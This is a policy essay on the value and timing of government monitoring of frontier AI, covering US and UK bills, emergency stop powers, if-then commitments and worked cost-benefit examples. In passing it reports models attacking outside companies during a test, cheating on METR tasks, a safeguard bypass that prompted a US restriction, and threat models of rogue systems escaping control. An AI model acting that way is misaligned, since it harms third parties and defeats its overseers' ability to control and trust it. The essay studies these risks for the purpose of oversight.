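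Anthropic's draft bill would allow the government to seek a court order halting a dangerous model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the threshold as a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would then have to ask a federal judge to halt the model. Baker Botts observes that no recently disclosed incident has done harm on that scale. The power could still apply, because the threshold concerns future harm.

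Incidents have prompted these bills more than government tests have. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported on the AI Kill Switch Act days after OpenAI disclosed the July attack. The act would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to shut down or slow dangerous models.

### The new Congress

The FRONTIER Act has been in the House Energy and Commerce Committee since 23 July. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September the Republican Jay Obernolte, who co-wrote the act, hoped for a November hearing and a December vote on a combined package of AI bills. The current Congress ends in early January, and any bill it hasn't passed will have to be reintroduced.

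Democrats won both houses in the November elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrat Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not yet agreed to the changes. Her version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. It would also widen incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when developers use AI to build new models. The disclosure and audit requirements would give the government a legal right to some of the information that METR could see only with Anthropic's agreement.

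The new majorities, at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, fall short of the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto. Bills that only provide information therefore look easier to pass than bills that can block a release. Saxena reported that Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley, said in September that disclosure and outside audits already had support from both the large developers and safety advocates. President Trump's June order, by contrast, expressly ruled out making its testing scheme a licence requirement.

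## What is monitoring worth if the window for regulation is very short?

Jack Clark called monitoring a "no regret" action. In his March 2025 newsletter, he asked whether his list of such actions would be enough if powerful AI arrived towards the end of 2026 or in 2027, and answered "almost certainly not!"

A small study of crisis planning gives some support to Clark's worry that an action can be useful on every timeline and still fall well short on the shortest. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) rates what a government would need to be able to do in a range of imagined AI emergencies. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest among abilities that would help without backfiring. But mobilising institutions was rated as enough to stop the crisis in only 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing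 a model already in use, which ranked first on that measure. The percentages are illustrative, because only 13 of 65 abilities were rated, each at most twice.

### Clark's "regretful actions"

Clark named three stronger actions that would make sense if powerful AI were about two years away, and that people might regret if it wasn't:

- Frontier developers could tighten their security enormously. This would make models harder to steal, but it would also slow research and make life miserable for staff, and companies might later drop the precautions as too onerous.
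- Governments could require outside testing before release. Clark expected this to add costly friction and provoke a backlash like the one over California's SB 1047.
- People worried about AI could publicise or even demonstrate particular misuses. If the misuse never happened, policymakers would be harder to convince next time, and if it was practical, the publicity might give someone the idea.

Much of what Clark feared losing was goodwill and credibility, which supporters of regulation would need again if timelines proved long.

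Critics replied that delay is the larger regret. They found it odd that Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, worried about annoyed engineers and slower progress when the company's own leaders speak of a real chance of catastrophe. Other readers thought he was arguing for taking the regretful actions more seriously, which fits his text better. In the worked example, the critics are right that delay is the worse mistake, but not regulating is still the better choice if the chance of danger is below 10%.

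*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues more narrowly that safety policy should assume the shorter plausible timelines, because it is far worse for a government to be unprepared for a dangerous capability than to build test facilities too early. That is a good reason to fund testers, but it doesn't settle whether companies should have to wait for the results, the question Clark hesitated over.

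Clark seems to have changed his position. In September 2026 he and 21 co-authors published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026). It suggested that policymakers consider requiring independent tests before companies use some AI systems even internally. Such tests would come earlier than the ones he had called regretful 18 months before.

### Fitting a response into the window

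Response time runs from a warning to a rule that is in force and obeyed. Monitoring can help only if it meets two conditions:

- Set-up time plus response time is no longer than the time left before the window closes.
- The warning comes at least one response time before the window closes.

Suppose the window closes in 24 months, a new monitoring office takes 9 months to set up, and a law takes 18 months. Even if the office issued a warning on its first day, the law would arrive in month 27, three months too late. If the government could respond in 6 months instead, any warning between month 9 and month 18 would be useful. An office that already exists could give useful warnings for the next six months even with the 18-month law, which is a good argument for setting one up early.

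A short window doesn't always favour regulating at once, because a law takes time to pass whether or not anyone measures first. With these figures, measuring first would make the law too late only if the window closes between 18 and 27 months from now. If it closes sooner, an ordinary law comes too late either way, and only something faster can help.

A law can easily take eighteen months or more. The British government introduced its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on 12 November 2025, according to DSIT's memorandum on the *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. Eleven months later, the government was still adding clauses. The law firm Gowling WLG expected the bill to become law later in 2026, but most of the work of applying it would follow: secondary legislation, new codes of practice and time for companies to prepare. In the United States, CSET, a research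 centre at Georgetown University, warned that comprehensive AI legislation may be years away.

Measurement can also use up the window for regulation. METR reported the acceleration at Anthropic about 13 months after it began, and a government that waited for such a report before acting would lose those months too.

### How far AI moves during one law

Suppose the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, slightly slower than METR's latest estimate. It would then grow about 23-fold in eighteen months (2^4.5). If legislators started when the best models could complete week-long tasks and took eighteen months, models could complete 23-week tasks by the time they finished. When Clark wrote, METR estimated a doubling time of seven months, which gives only a sixfold increase over the same period.

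The same arithmetic gives the point at which a government has to start. If it wants a rule in force by the time models can do tasks of length L, and its response time is R and the doubling time is D, it must start when they reach

L / 2^(R/D)

If L is 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work, a government that takes 18 months to respond must start when models reach 44 hours, roughly the level of the best models in November 2026. A government that takes three months can wait until they reach about 600 hours. The slower government therefore has to act on much weaker evidence.

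The figures show how much the situation that prompted a law might change before the law takes effect. Longer tasks are not dangerous in themselves, so a 23-fold increase in task length doesn't mean 23 times the danger.

The doubling could also speed up. Chan and colleagues consider what would happen once AI did all AI research. Better models would act as a larger research workforce, but each further improvement would be harder to find. The "returns to research effort", r, measures the balance between these effects. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Central estimates for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, the pace would rise tenfold in about a year and a half. At that pace, an 18-month legislative process would span 15 years of progress at today's rate.

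Those estimates come from limited data. Chan and colleagues add that a shortage of computing power for experiments and the length of training runs, which can take three months or more, might slow progress. They still conclude that governments should prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence emerges, because progress on that scale would be too fast for normal policymaking.

### When the warning comes too late

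The worked example assumed that every alarm came in time. Here, a late warning about a dangerous system counts as no warning, but a false alarm still leads to an unnecessary rule, however late it is. As before, the rule costs 10, the danger costs 100, and the test detects 70% of dangerous systems and raises a false alarm for 10% of safe ones.

If a share q of the warnings come in time, the test in effect detects only 0.7q of dangers. A government that puts the chance of danger at 20% needs a detection rate of at least 60% to justify waiting, so q must be at least 0.6 / 0.7, or about 86%. Below that, its best choice is to regulate at once. If only half the warnings came in time, it would expect to lose 14.5 by waiting, compared with 10 by regulating at once.

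Without monitoring, a government that puts the chance of danger at 5% would do nothing. Each danger it catches in time saves 90, so if all warnings are timely, the expected gain is 5% × 70% × 90 = 3.15. False alarms subtract 95% × 10% × 10 = 0.95. If a warning is timely with probability q, monitoring is therefore worth 3.15q − 0.95, or zero if that figure is negative.

| Warnings that come in time | Value if danger is 20% likely | Value if danger is 5% likely |
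| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 90% | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| 75% | 0 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.6 |
| 25% | 0 | 0 |

In the bottom row, even the less worried government should ignore the alarms, because only about 8% of those it could still act on would be genuine, below the 10% at which regulating makes sense. If monitoring also costs 1, the share of timely warnings has to be at least 94% for the worried government and 62% for the less worried one.

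The value of late information thus depends on what a government would do without it. Without monitoring, the more worried government would already have a rule in force, so each late warning means harm that it let happen by waiting. The less worried government would have suffered the harm anyway, so every timely warning is a gain. For people with short timelines who also think the danger is high, their own estimates imply that the government should regulate now. But if they expect it to do nothing, they still have reason to support even patchy monitoring.

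A government may also be able to gain time by temporarily limiting developers. Suppose the limit prevents any harm until the test results arrive, so that no warning is late. The more worried government then expects to lose 8.2 plus the cost of the limit, which is better than regulating outright if the limit costs less than 1.8. For the less worried government, if half of its warnings would otherwise be late, the limit is worth up to about 1.6.

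### Triggers with actions agreed in advance

Much of a government's response time goes on arguing about what to do. With a trigger, people have that argument before the warning.

AI companies already use such "if-then" rules. As *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025) describes them, a developer names a dangerous ability, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon, and lists the security and safeguards it would need to handle a model with that ability. If tests find the ability before the safeguards are ready, the developer stops advancing its models until they are.

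Painter, METR's policy director, likes these rules because people can accept them without agreeing on timelines. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) wanted companies to adopt such rules as a stopgap until regulations were complete. They also wanted governments to start building the capacity to halt development of models with worrying capabilities.

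IFP suggests that if automated AI research passes a threshold that experts have judged likely to bring severe risks, the government should encourage developers to move staff and computing power into safety work or into spreading existing AI more widely. IFP doesn't claim that today's evidence justifies this. It mainly wants government and industry to have a plan for responding to a sudden jump in capabilities.

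In 2025, several developers announced that new models had triggered early-warning alerts, or that they could not rule out the models having crossed a threshold, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

Some of these alarms will be false. If a government tests ten safe models a year and each has a 10% chance of raising a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm that year is about 65%. Mengesha warns in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that false alarms erode a system's credibility and create pressure to relax its standards, while missed alarms let harm build up unnoticed.

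If a government waits for a second test to confirm the first, and the two tests err independently, false alarms fall from 10% to 1%, but detection falls from 70% to 49%. That detection rate is too low to help the more worried government, even if every warning is timely. For the less worried one, the value of monitoring falls only slightly, from 2.2 to 2.1. It may be better to respond to the first alarm with a mild, temporary measure while the second test runs.

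People may also disagree about whether a model has crossed the line. Mengesha cites experiments modelled on climate negotiations, in which players could pay together to avoid a catastrophe. When they didn't know the threshold, cooperation collapsed, even among players who wanted it to succeed. AI thresholds are similarly uncertain. METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 to over 270 hours depending on how it counted cheating, so two officials could have read the same test in opposite ways. Painter says it is getting harder to find tasks that models fail, and suggests that some triggers may need to use incident reports or data on how people use AI.

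Voluntary triggers can also fail when developers are racing each other. Early versions had an escape clause that let a developer continue if it thought other AI systems had already put the world in serious danger, as long as it alerted the authorities and called for the state to intervene. Mengesha notes that Anthropic's policy allows the company to weaken its safeguards if another developer passes a threshold without them. A legal trigger could bind every company in a country, but not their foreign rivals.

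Mengesha proposes a public registry to make the plans fit together. A public authority would publish a set of possible crises, and developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would use. An organisation that failed to act when the conditions it had filed were met could forfeit a bond. The registry could reveal, for example, that two agencies each expect the other to take charge. But it would work only if the organisations kept their plans up to date, and Mengesha expects companies to resist because firm commitments reduce their flexibility.

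### Emergency powers

Officials with an emergency power can act without waiting for a new law. In June 2026, the US restricted two of Anthropic's models three days after one of them was publicly released. According to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It finished restoring access on 1 July, after training a filter to block the method of bypassing its safeguards that had worried officials.

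The episode also shows how such a power can go wrong. The government did not publish the order, its legal basis or a specific national security finding. Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow and already known, and that other public models could do much the same. Without the government's evidence, outsiders can't tell whether officials acted on a timely warning or a false alarm. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a legal process "grounded in technical facts".

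Deliberate misuse is a greater worry. Chan and colleagues point out that a government with badly designed powers could slow research at every company except one it favours. An emergency power is safer if it expires after a few weeks, the government must give reasons for using it, and a court can quickly overturn the order. These limits would add little delay, because the court could hear the case after the order took effect.

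Rules for stopping AI systems are still few and incomplete. Perez examined 40 laws and other policy documents in the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements to be able to stop a system, and none fully explained who should coordinate the stop, what evidence to preserve or when the system could resume.

Legal authority may not be enough, either. Perez had two language models classify 1,213 incidents of harm from AI, and found that nobody stopped the system in about 80% of them. In the incidents involving AI agents where a stop would have been possible, mostly the technical means were missing. Barnett and colleagues expect shutdown to be fairly simple while a rogue system runs in a few data centres that officials can find, but tracking it down could be effectively impossible if it spreads to personal computers. So officials may have much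 less time to use an emergency power than legislators have to pass a law.

British politicians have debated such a power this year. *Alex Sobel's amendment* proposed adding "last-resort powers" to the cyber security bill, which would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or the AI systems in them during an emergency. The powers were meant for a "catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) reported in September that the government had rejected the idea, arguing that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if the model remained available elsewhere. That objection is fair when the danger comes from abroad, but weaker when the system is running in a British data centre.

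The next month, the government proposed a different power for the same bill. Smith (2026) reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the government would have very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Mondaq's *Cyber And AI Regulation In The UK* judged that the bill was giving more power to ministers than to those who scrutinise them. Inspection could bring warnings sooner, but it wouldn't by itself shorten the time it takes to respond to them.

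A broad power can still be slow to use. In March 2026 the House of Lords backed a government amendment that lets a minister rewrite online safety law to deal with illegal AI-generated content. According to de Wolfe's *Lords vote will make it illegal to supply AI chatbots…*, a Home Office minister defended the power's breadth on the grounds that AI was changing too quickly for fixed categories. Baroness Kidron, an independent peer, called it "limitless in wording but uncertain in application" and complained that it would take too long. The minister would still have to consult and then get both Houses to approve the regulations, so Parliament had accepted much of the risk of an emergency power without getting the speed.

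*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) goes much further, proposing an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI worldwide, for decades if necessary. It rates the risk of authoritarian control as relatively low, but that risk is hard to judge in advance because it depends on who could order the halt and who could end it. The Off Switch would also take years of diplomacy and construction, so it can't help a government whose window closes in 2027 unless much of the work is already under way.

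### Agreements already signed and measures that start in weeks

The US government delayed the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in June 2026 without using an emergency power. OpenAI complied under protest and released the model about two weeks later. Perez traces the government's leverage to voluntary agreements on access to models, the first of which OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024. Because of these agreements, officials and OpenAI already had some basis for deciding who could test the model and how to protect trade secrets.

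The company could have refused, and a developer is most likely to stop cooperating when the government finds something serious. Officials who fear losing access may also hesitate to act on a bad result.

CSET lists measures that agencies could begin under their existing powers:

- Intelligence agencies could warn developers about attempts to steal their models.
- CAISI and the national laboratories could continue using classified data to test models for chemical and biological risks.
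- The Department of Homeland Security could plan for emergencies caused by criminals using AI or by systems escaping control.

Monitoring measures are cheap and have little downside if AI progress slows. Their main risk is that a government will think it is prepared because it has them, even though none of them lets it stop a model. CSET expects that protecting models from hostile states could take years.

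Mengesha and colleagues rated 13 government abilities and found that in some scenarios where people lost control of AI, the government needed 12 of them and had no substitute for any of the 12. A government that begins with whatever is quickest may still lack an ability it turns out to need, such as the authority to order a data centre to shut down.

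## What is monitoring worth if the window for regulation is very long?

If the window for regulation is very long, a government has plenty of time to turn a warning into a rule, but it may pay for monitoring for decades before it has anything to decide.

### The break-even date

In the worked example, the test was worth 1.8 to a government that put the chance of danger at 20%. Suppose, again with invented inputs, that the government will decide in T years whether to regulate, monitoring costs 0.1 a year until then, and the results have no other use.

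The costs come years before the benefit, so the government has to discount. At a discount rate of 5%, it treats 1 today as equal to 1.05 next year, because it could have spent the money on something else that brings a return. With interest at that rate, yearly payments of 0.1 add up by the decision date to

0.1 × (1.05^T − 1) / 0.05 = 2 × (1.05^T − 1)

Monitoring breaks even when this equals 1.8, or 1.05^T = 1.9, which gives T = ln 1.9 / ln 1.05, or about 13 years. If the decision comes sooner, monitoring that starts today is worth its cost. If it comes later, the government would have done better to wait before starting.

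If monitoring also brings benefits of 0.05 a year in the meantime, for example by helping officials respond to incidents, its net cost halves. The break-even condition becomes 1.05^T = 2.8, and T rises to about 21 years. If these benefits are worth 0.1 a year or more, monitoring never loses money, however late the decision comes, which makes it a no-regret policy.

The result is sensitive to some inputs and not to others:

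| Change to the example | Break-even date |
| --- | --- |
| None | 13 years |
| Present uses worth 0.05 a year | 21 years |
| No discounting | 18 years |
| Discount rate of 10% | 11 years |
| Press reports and voluntary disclosures already detect 65% of dangers | 8 years |
| The rule and the danger are both five times as large | 35 years |

The size of the decision matters much more than the discount rate. If one unit is $1 billion, the office in the first row costs $100 million a year, about what reformers want for CAISI, and the rule it is preparing for costs society $10 billion. In the last row, the office costs the same but the rule costs $50 billion.

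If transformative AI never comes and the government never has to decide, it pays 0.1 a year for monitoring forever. Without discounting, the total would grow without limit, but at a 5% discount rate the payments are worth 0.1 / 0.05 = 2 today. The most the government can lose on monitoring itself is then a fifth of what the rule would have cost.

### What monitoring is good for in the meantime

On the same scale, the present uses of monitoring would have to be worth $50 million a year to move the break-even point to 21 years, and $100 million a year to cover the whole cost. Nobody seems to have added up what these uses are worth, but there is some evidence of the value of each kind.

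The best evidence that monitoring is useful comes from security. OpenAI and Anthropic have credited UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities in their models. When testers find a flaw first, the developer can fix it before an attacker uses it, which is useful whether or not transformative AI is near.

The evidence on incident response is mostly about what went wrong without monitoring. A reporting duty would have led to an earlier report of the Medicare intrusion, but would probably have cut the delay by less than half.

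Governments also buy AI systems, and they can use tests to decide which ones to avoid. According to Whittlestone and Clark, NIST's 2019 tests of facial recognition came with 1,200 pages of technical analysis that identified faults in particular products. A police force choosing between those products could have used the analysis, though many buyers may not have.

The benefits to public knowledge are easy to overlook because they often appear outside government. The Gender Shades study of facial recognition, for example, built on a dataset and a method of analysis that NIST had developed. Whittlestone and Clark also expect government testers to be useful advisers on fast-moving technology to colleagues elsewhere in the public sector.

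Most of these benefits come from testing products and collecting incident reports. A register of chips helps to enforce export controls but otherwise has fewer everyday uses. A government that expects a long wait should therefore spend more of its budget on systems people already use, and less on preparing for systems that may be decades away.

### What wears out and what builds up

The calculation so far assumes that monitoring is as useful in year 20 as in year 1. Several things could make it less useful.

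Tests and thresholds go out of date fastest. METR's enlarged set of tasks lasted only months, so an office that operates for 20 years would have to replace its tests many times. Its yearly budget has to cover that work, or the office will end up with a long record of results that are no longer very useful.

Staff and budgets are also insecure. Experts have even less reason to turn down industry pay if the important decision is far off. CAISI lost its director and its freedom to publish between April and June 2026. An American office that lasted 20 years would go through five presidential elections. Establishing the office in statute would help, though Congress could still cut its budget. The draft Great American AI Act would establish CAISI in statute, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*.

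Long contact with developers can make testers too friendly toward them. Testers need the companies' cooperation while access is voluntary, and some will hope to work for those companies. A legal right of access would reduce the first problem but not the second.

At the 10% false alarm rate assumed earlier, an office that tests ten safe models a year will raise about 20 false alarms in 20 years, and officials may lose trust in the test and ignore the next alarm. If they act on only a fraction *a* of alarms, the expected loss in the worked example becomes 20 − 11.8*a*, which is below the loss of 10 from regulating at once only if *a* is above 85%. For the more worried government, the test therefore becomes worthless if officials ignore about one alarm in six. For the less worried government, the test's value falls in proportion to the share of alarms ignored.

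Other things become more valuable with time, most clearly a long data series, because nobody can go back and collect it. In an example from Whittlestone and Clark, a government that tracked the use of AI for both attack and defence in hacking could see whether attack was improving faster. METR could detect the acceleration at Anthropic only because it had scores from earlier models to compare with those of new ones.

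A series loses much of this value if the office changes its tests without linking the old results to the new. The office can link them by running both sets of tests on the same models for a while, before the old set becomes too easy. This costs more, but without it the office would have several short series instead of one long one.

Skilled staff and working relations with developers also take years to build. US officials were able to delay GPT-5.6 partly because of agreements made nearly two years earlier. But an office can lose these assets within a year if staff leave or relations with developers worsen.

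The break-even date depends considerably on whether monitoring gains or loses value overall. If its information loses 5% of its value each year, the date moves from 13 years to 9. If the information gains 2% a year, the date moves to 17.

### The case for treating AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case for a long timeline in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025. They call AI "normal" but accept that it may be transformative. Narayanan told Yascha Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, that AI might matter as much as electricity or the industrial revolutions. But he expects the change to take decades because of the many bottlenecks between a new capability and its effects. Companies have to build products around it, reorganise their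 work and deal with regulators.

They would reject the break-even calculation. They think nobody can put meaningful probabilities on AI risks, because there is no set of similar past events to count and no precise model to reason from. They want governments to prefer policies that are helpful, or at least harmless, even if the assumptions behind them prove wrong, which is close to asking for low regret.

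Narayanan and Kapoor still want governments to reduce uncertainty, and they distinguish risks where this is possible from risks where it mostly isn't. In early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was already either on course or not, and further observations settled which. A 10% chance of nuclear war within ten years mostly reflects events that haven't happened yet, so closer observation won't remove much of the uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor put catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its makers didn't intend with disastrous results, in the same class as the asteroid. If they are right, information about that risk is highly valuable.

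But unlike people with short timelines, they care more about gathering evidence on how people use AI than on what the most advanced model can do. They say researchers know very little about how criminals and other attackers use AI, and that the AI Incident Database relies on news reports, which cover an unrepresentative selection of events. They suggest requiring companies to supply some of the missing facts, and they want governments assessing any AI policy to consider how it would affect the supply of evidence.

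Their larger aim is resilience, the capacity to take a shock and keep working. A government builds it by acting before harm occurs to limit the damage when it does. They sort measures for building resilience into four groups and call the first three "no regret":

- protecting institutions that AI may weaken, such as the free press
- building the capacity to respond, through transparency requirements, research and more technical expertise in government
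- measures that help in any future, including early warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers
- spreading AI more widely, for example through open models and competition

They admit that the last group could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They would pursue it cautiously and be ready to change course. But a government that isn't monitoring AI wouldn't know when to change course.

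So the leading advocates of a long timeline support most of measurement-first policy. But they oppose nonproliferation, meaning attempts to limit who can obtain powerful AI, because they think it is unenforceable and concentrates power. They would presumably worry about a chip register built to make a future limit on training enforceable for the same reasons.

#### What they have said since

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for Asterisk with their main opponents, from the team behind *AI 2027*. Their opponents expected AI to transform the world radically within ten years, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected gradual economic growth.

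The following May, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that people on both sides supported transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers, but that the federal government had yet to act on any of them. They blamed the way the United States makes policy. Resilience needs legislators, agencies and local bodies to work together, and each can obstruct the rest, whereas the president can act alone to restrict a few companies.

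The journalist Derek Thompson agreed with them about jobs but thought AI's dangers could justify stopping companies from selling some products. They replied that publicly available models were at most a few months behind the best ones, so restrictions could provide only a few months' delay, and that schools, hospitals and power grids should use that time to improve their defences. They objected less to voluntary testing before release, which could give defenders some warning.

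That essay concedes that an attacker doesn't have to wait for companies to reorganise their work. The economy could take decades to absorb AI while a government has to decide what to do about hacking or biological weapons within a year or two. In that case, a long timeline for transformative AI doesn't give a long window for every rule, and the break-even date for monitoring dangerous capabilities could fall well within the period that matters.

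The events of July 2026 also weaken one of their arguments. In 2025 they wrote that nobody would give an AI system access to consequential decisions until it had proved reliable in less critical work, and that bad behaviour there would lead to an immediate shutdown and redesign. OpenAI's models attacked outside companies during a test, before any such trial. Although the attack was far from a catastrophe, and a defender of the normal view could say it led to the kind of correction they predicted, it happened at a stage they had treated as safe.

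In September 2026 Narayanan responded to Anthropic's estimate that Claude was leading about a quarter of its research. He thought it showed that people were handing over tasks, which is very different from showing that research was progressing faster. A year earlier, many people had expected software output to increase enormously once AI wrote nearly all the code. Many teams had since come close to having AI write all that code, but they shipped products only moderately faster. He argued that people remain the bottleneck because they still do the work between tasks, which nobody can specify precisely.

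He also thought this bottleneck kept people in control, and that a fully closed loop, in which AI improves itself without them, would be a better target for regulation than a compute threshold. To use that target, a government would have to know how often people still check and direct the work inside a company, which few outsiders can see today. So although he thought an intelligence explosion was far off, he gave governments something specific to monitor.

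Critics think the loop will close much sooner. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, wrote in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that this would happen within two to ten years and make its opponents' estimates of AI's limits irrelevant. The dispute was still open in late 2026. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* set METR's report on Anthropic against an analysis by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that AI progress had sped up but each further improvement was costing more than the last. A government can't settle the dispute by picking a side, which is a reason to look at what it would lose by waiting.

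### Could a government start later?

If the government knew the date of the decision, it could save a great deal by waiting. Suppose the decision is 30 years away and an office needs five years to get ready. In present value, a government that starts paying 0.1 a year today has a net loss of 1.1, while one that starts in year 25 has a net gain of 0.3.

Without a known date, the government has to decide each year whether to wait another year. Waiting saves it 0.1. But the office takes five years to set up, so waiting also leaves the government without information if the decision falls in the sixth year from now. The information would be worth 1.8 then, or about 1.4 today. So the government should start now if the chance of the decision falling in that year is above 0.1 / 1.4, or about 7%.

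This condition is hard to meet. Someone who thought the decision equally likely in any of the next 50 years would put 2% on each year, and should delay monitoring unless its present uses covered at least 72% of the cost. For people with long and very uncertain timelines, the case for starting now therefore depends mainly on monitoring's present uses, or on a decision important enough to justify monitoring for longer beforehand.

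The government also has to know when the chance has risen to 7%, and there are good reasons to doubt it would. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, warn that "normal" doesn't mean predictable. Official bodies have often misjudged technologies that grow exponentially. Winter and Bullock give the example of the International Energy Agency, which for over a decade predicted that the growth of solar power would level off or fall, while the industry grew by about 25% a year. A government that waited for a similar body to announce that the date was near would probably start late.

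The calculation leaves out other drawbacks of waiting. Chips spread in the meantime and become harder to track, and the data will always be missing the years before monitoring began.

There is still a case for waiting. An office that starts now may prepare for the wrong technology. For instance, officials might spend years perfecting a single test before release, but a system that keeps learning after its release would need repeated tests. Warning signs may also come early enough to act on. Whittlestone and Clark note that the AI technologies causing problems in 2021 had been in research and development for well over a decade, so a government could have anticipated them with fairly simple monitoring of published research.

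### Spending in stages

A government could keep a small team that follows research, compute and incidents, and expand it into a full office when the team sees signs that a decision on regulation is coming.

The table below gives the net value today of three plans. It assumes that a full office already exists and costs 0.1 a year, that a small team costs 0.02 a year, and that the small team gives five years' notice, just enough time to rebuild the full office. It leaves out the present uses of monitoring.

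| Plan | Decision in 3 years | Decision in 30 years | No decision ever |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full office throughout | 1.3 | −1.1 | −2.0 |
| Full office for ten years, then a small team until it gives notice | 1.3 | −0.6 | −1.0 |
| Small team from the start | −0.1 | 0.0 | −0.4 |

The small team does best if the decision is far away, but it is no use if the decision comes in three years, because there is no time to build the full office. Spending more in the first ten years and cutting back afterwards protects against an early decision and roughly halves the loss from a late one. By the minimax regret rule, this plan is the best of the three and better than no monitoring. This depends on the five years' notice, because if the small team misses the signs, the government will have closed the full office just before needing it.

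The order matters because pilot projects usually do the reverse, starting small and expanding. Whittlestone and Clark's advice to start small made sense in 2021, when nobody knew which measurements would be useful. Now that several governments have working test offices and some forecasters expect transformative AI within a few years, shrinking those offices to a pilot would give up the protection they provide when it might be needed.

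### Review dates and sunset clauses

A plan to cut back monitoring later is hard to carry out, because the office's staff and supporters will always have a reason to continue. It helps to set a date in advance for reviewing the results. Reviewers could ask whether any finding had changed a decision, whether the present uses were worth what they cost, and whether AI research had become more or less dependent on people. The reviewers should not come from the office or the companies it tests.

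A review achieves little if the reviewers can't change much. Winter and Bullock give the EU's AI Act as an example. The law requires regular reviews and lets officials update many details, but its core definitions are fixed. For instance, the Act regulates models, and it is often unclear whether a modified model counts as a new one, but officials can't resolve that by regulating companies instead.

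A sunset clause is stronger, because the law expires on a set date unless legislators renew it. Supporters of a monitoring programme then have to gather the votes to keep it, instead of opponents having to gather the votes to end it. This partly addresses the worry that emergency powers will outlast the emergency. Winter and Bullock themselves say that regulatory schemes are harder to change than people expect, and a duty to report could easily stay in force long after the information stops being useful.

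The clause also gives opponents an easy way to end a programme, since they only have to prevent a vote. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that American policymaking has too many points at which a bill can fail, so a useful programme could lapse for reasons unrelated to AI. A government could reduce this risk by setting the expiry date a year or more after the review, so that legislators have the findings and time to act on them.

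Sunset clauses suit compulsory reports and audits better than basic data collection. Reports and audits impose duties on companies, so it is reasonable to make legislators justify them again every five or ten years. Legislators can restore a lapsed duty if they need it, but they can't easily fill a gap in a data series. The cheapest measurements, such as incident counts and a basic record of what leading models can do, should probably continue without an expiry date, even when the reporting and audit requirements lapse.
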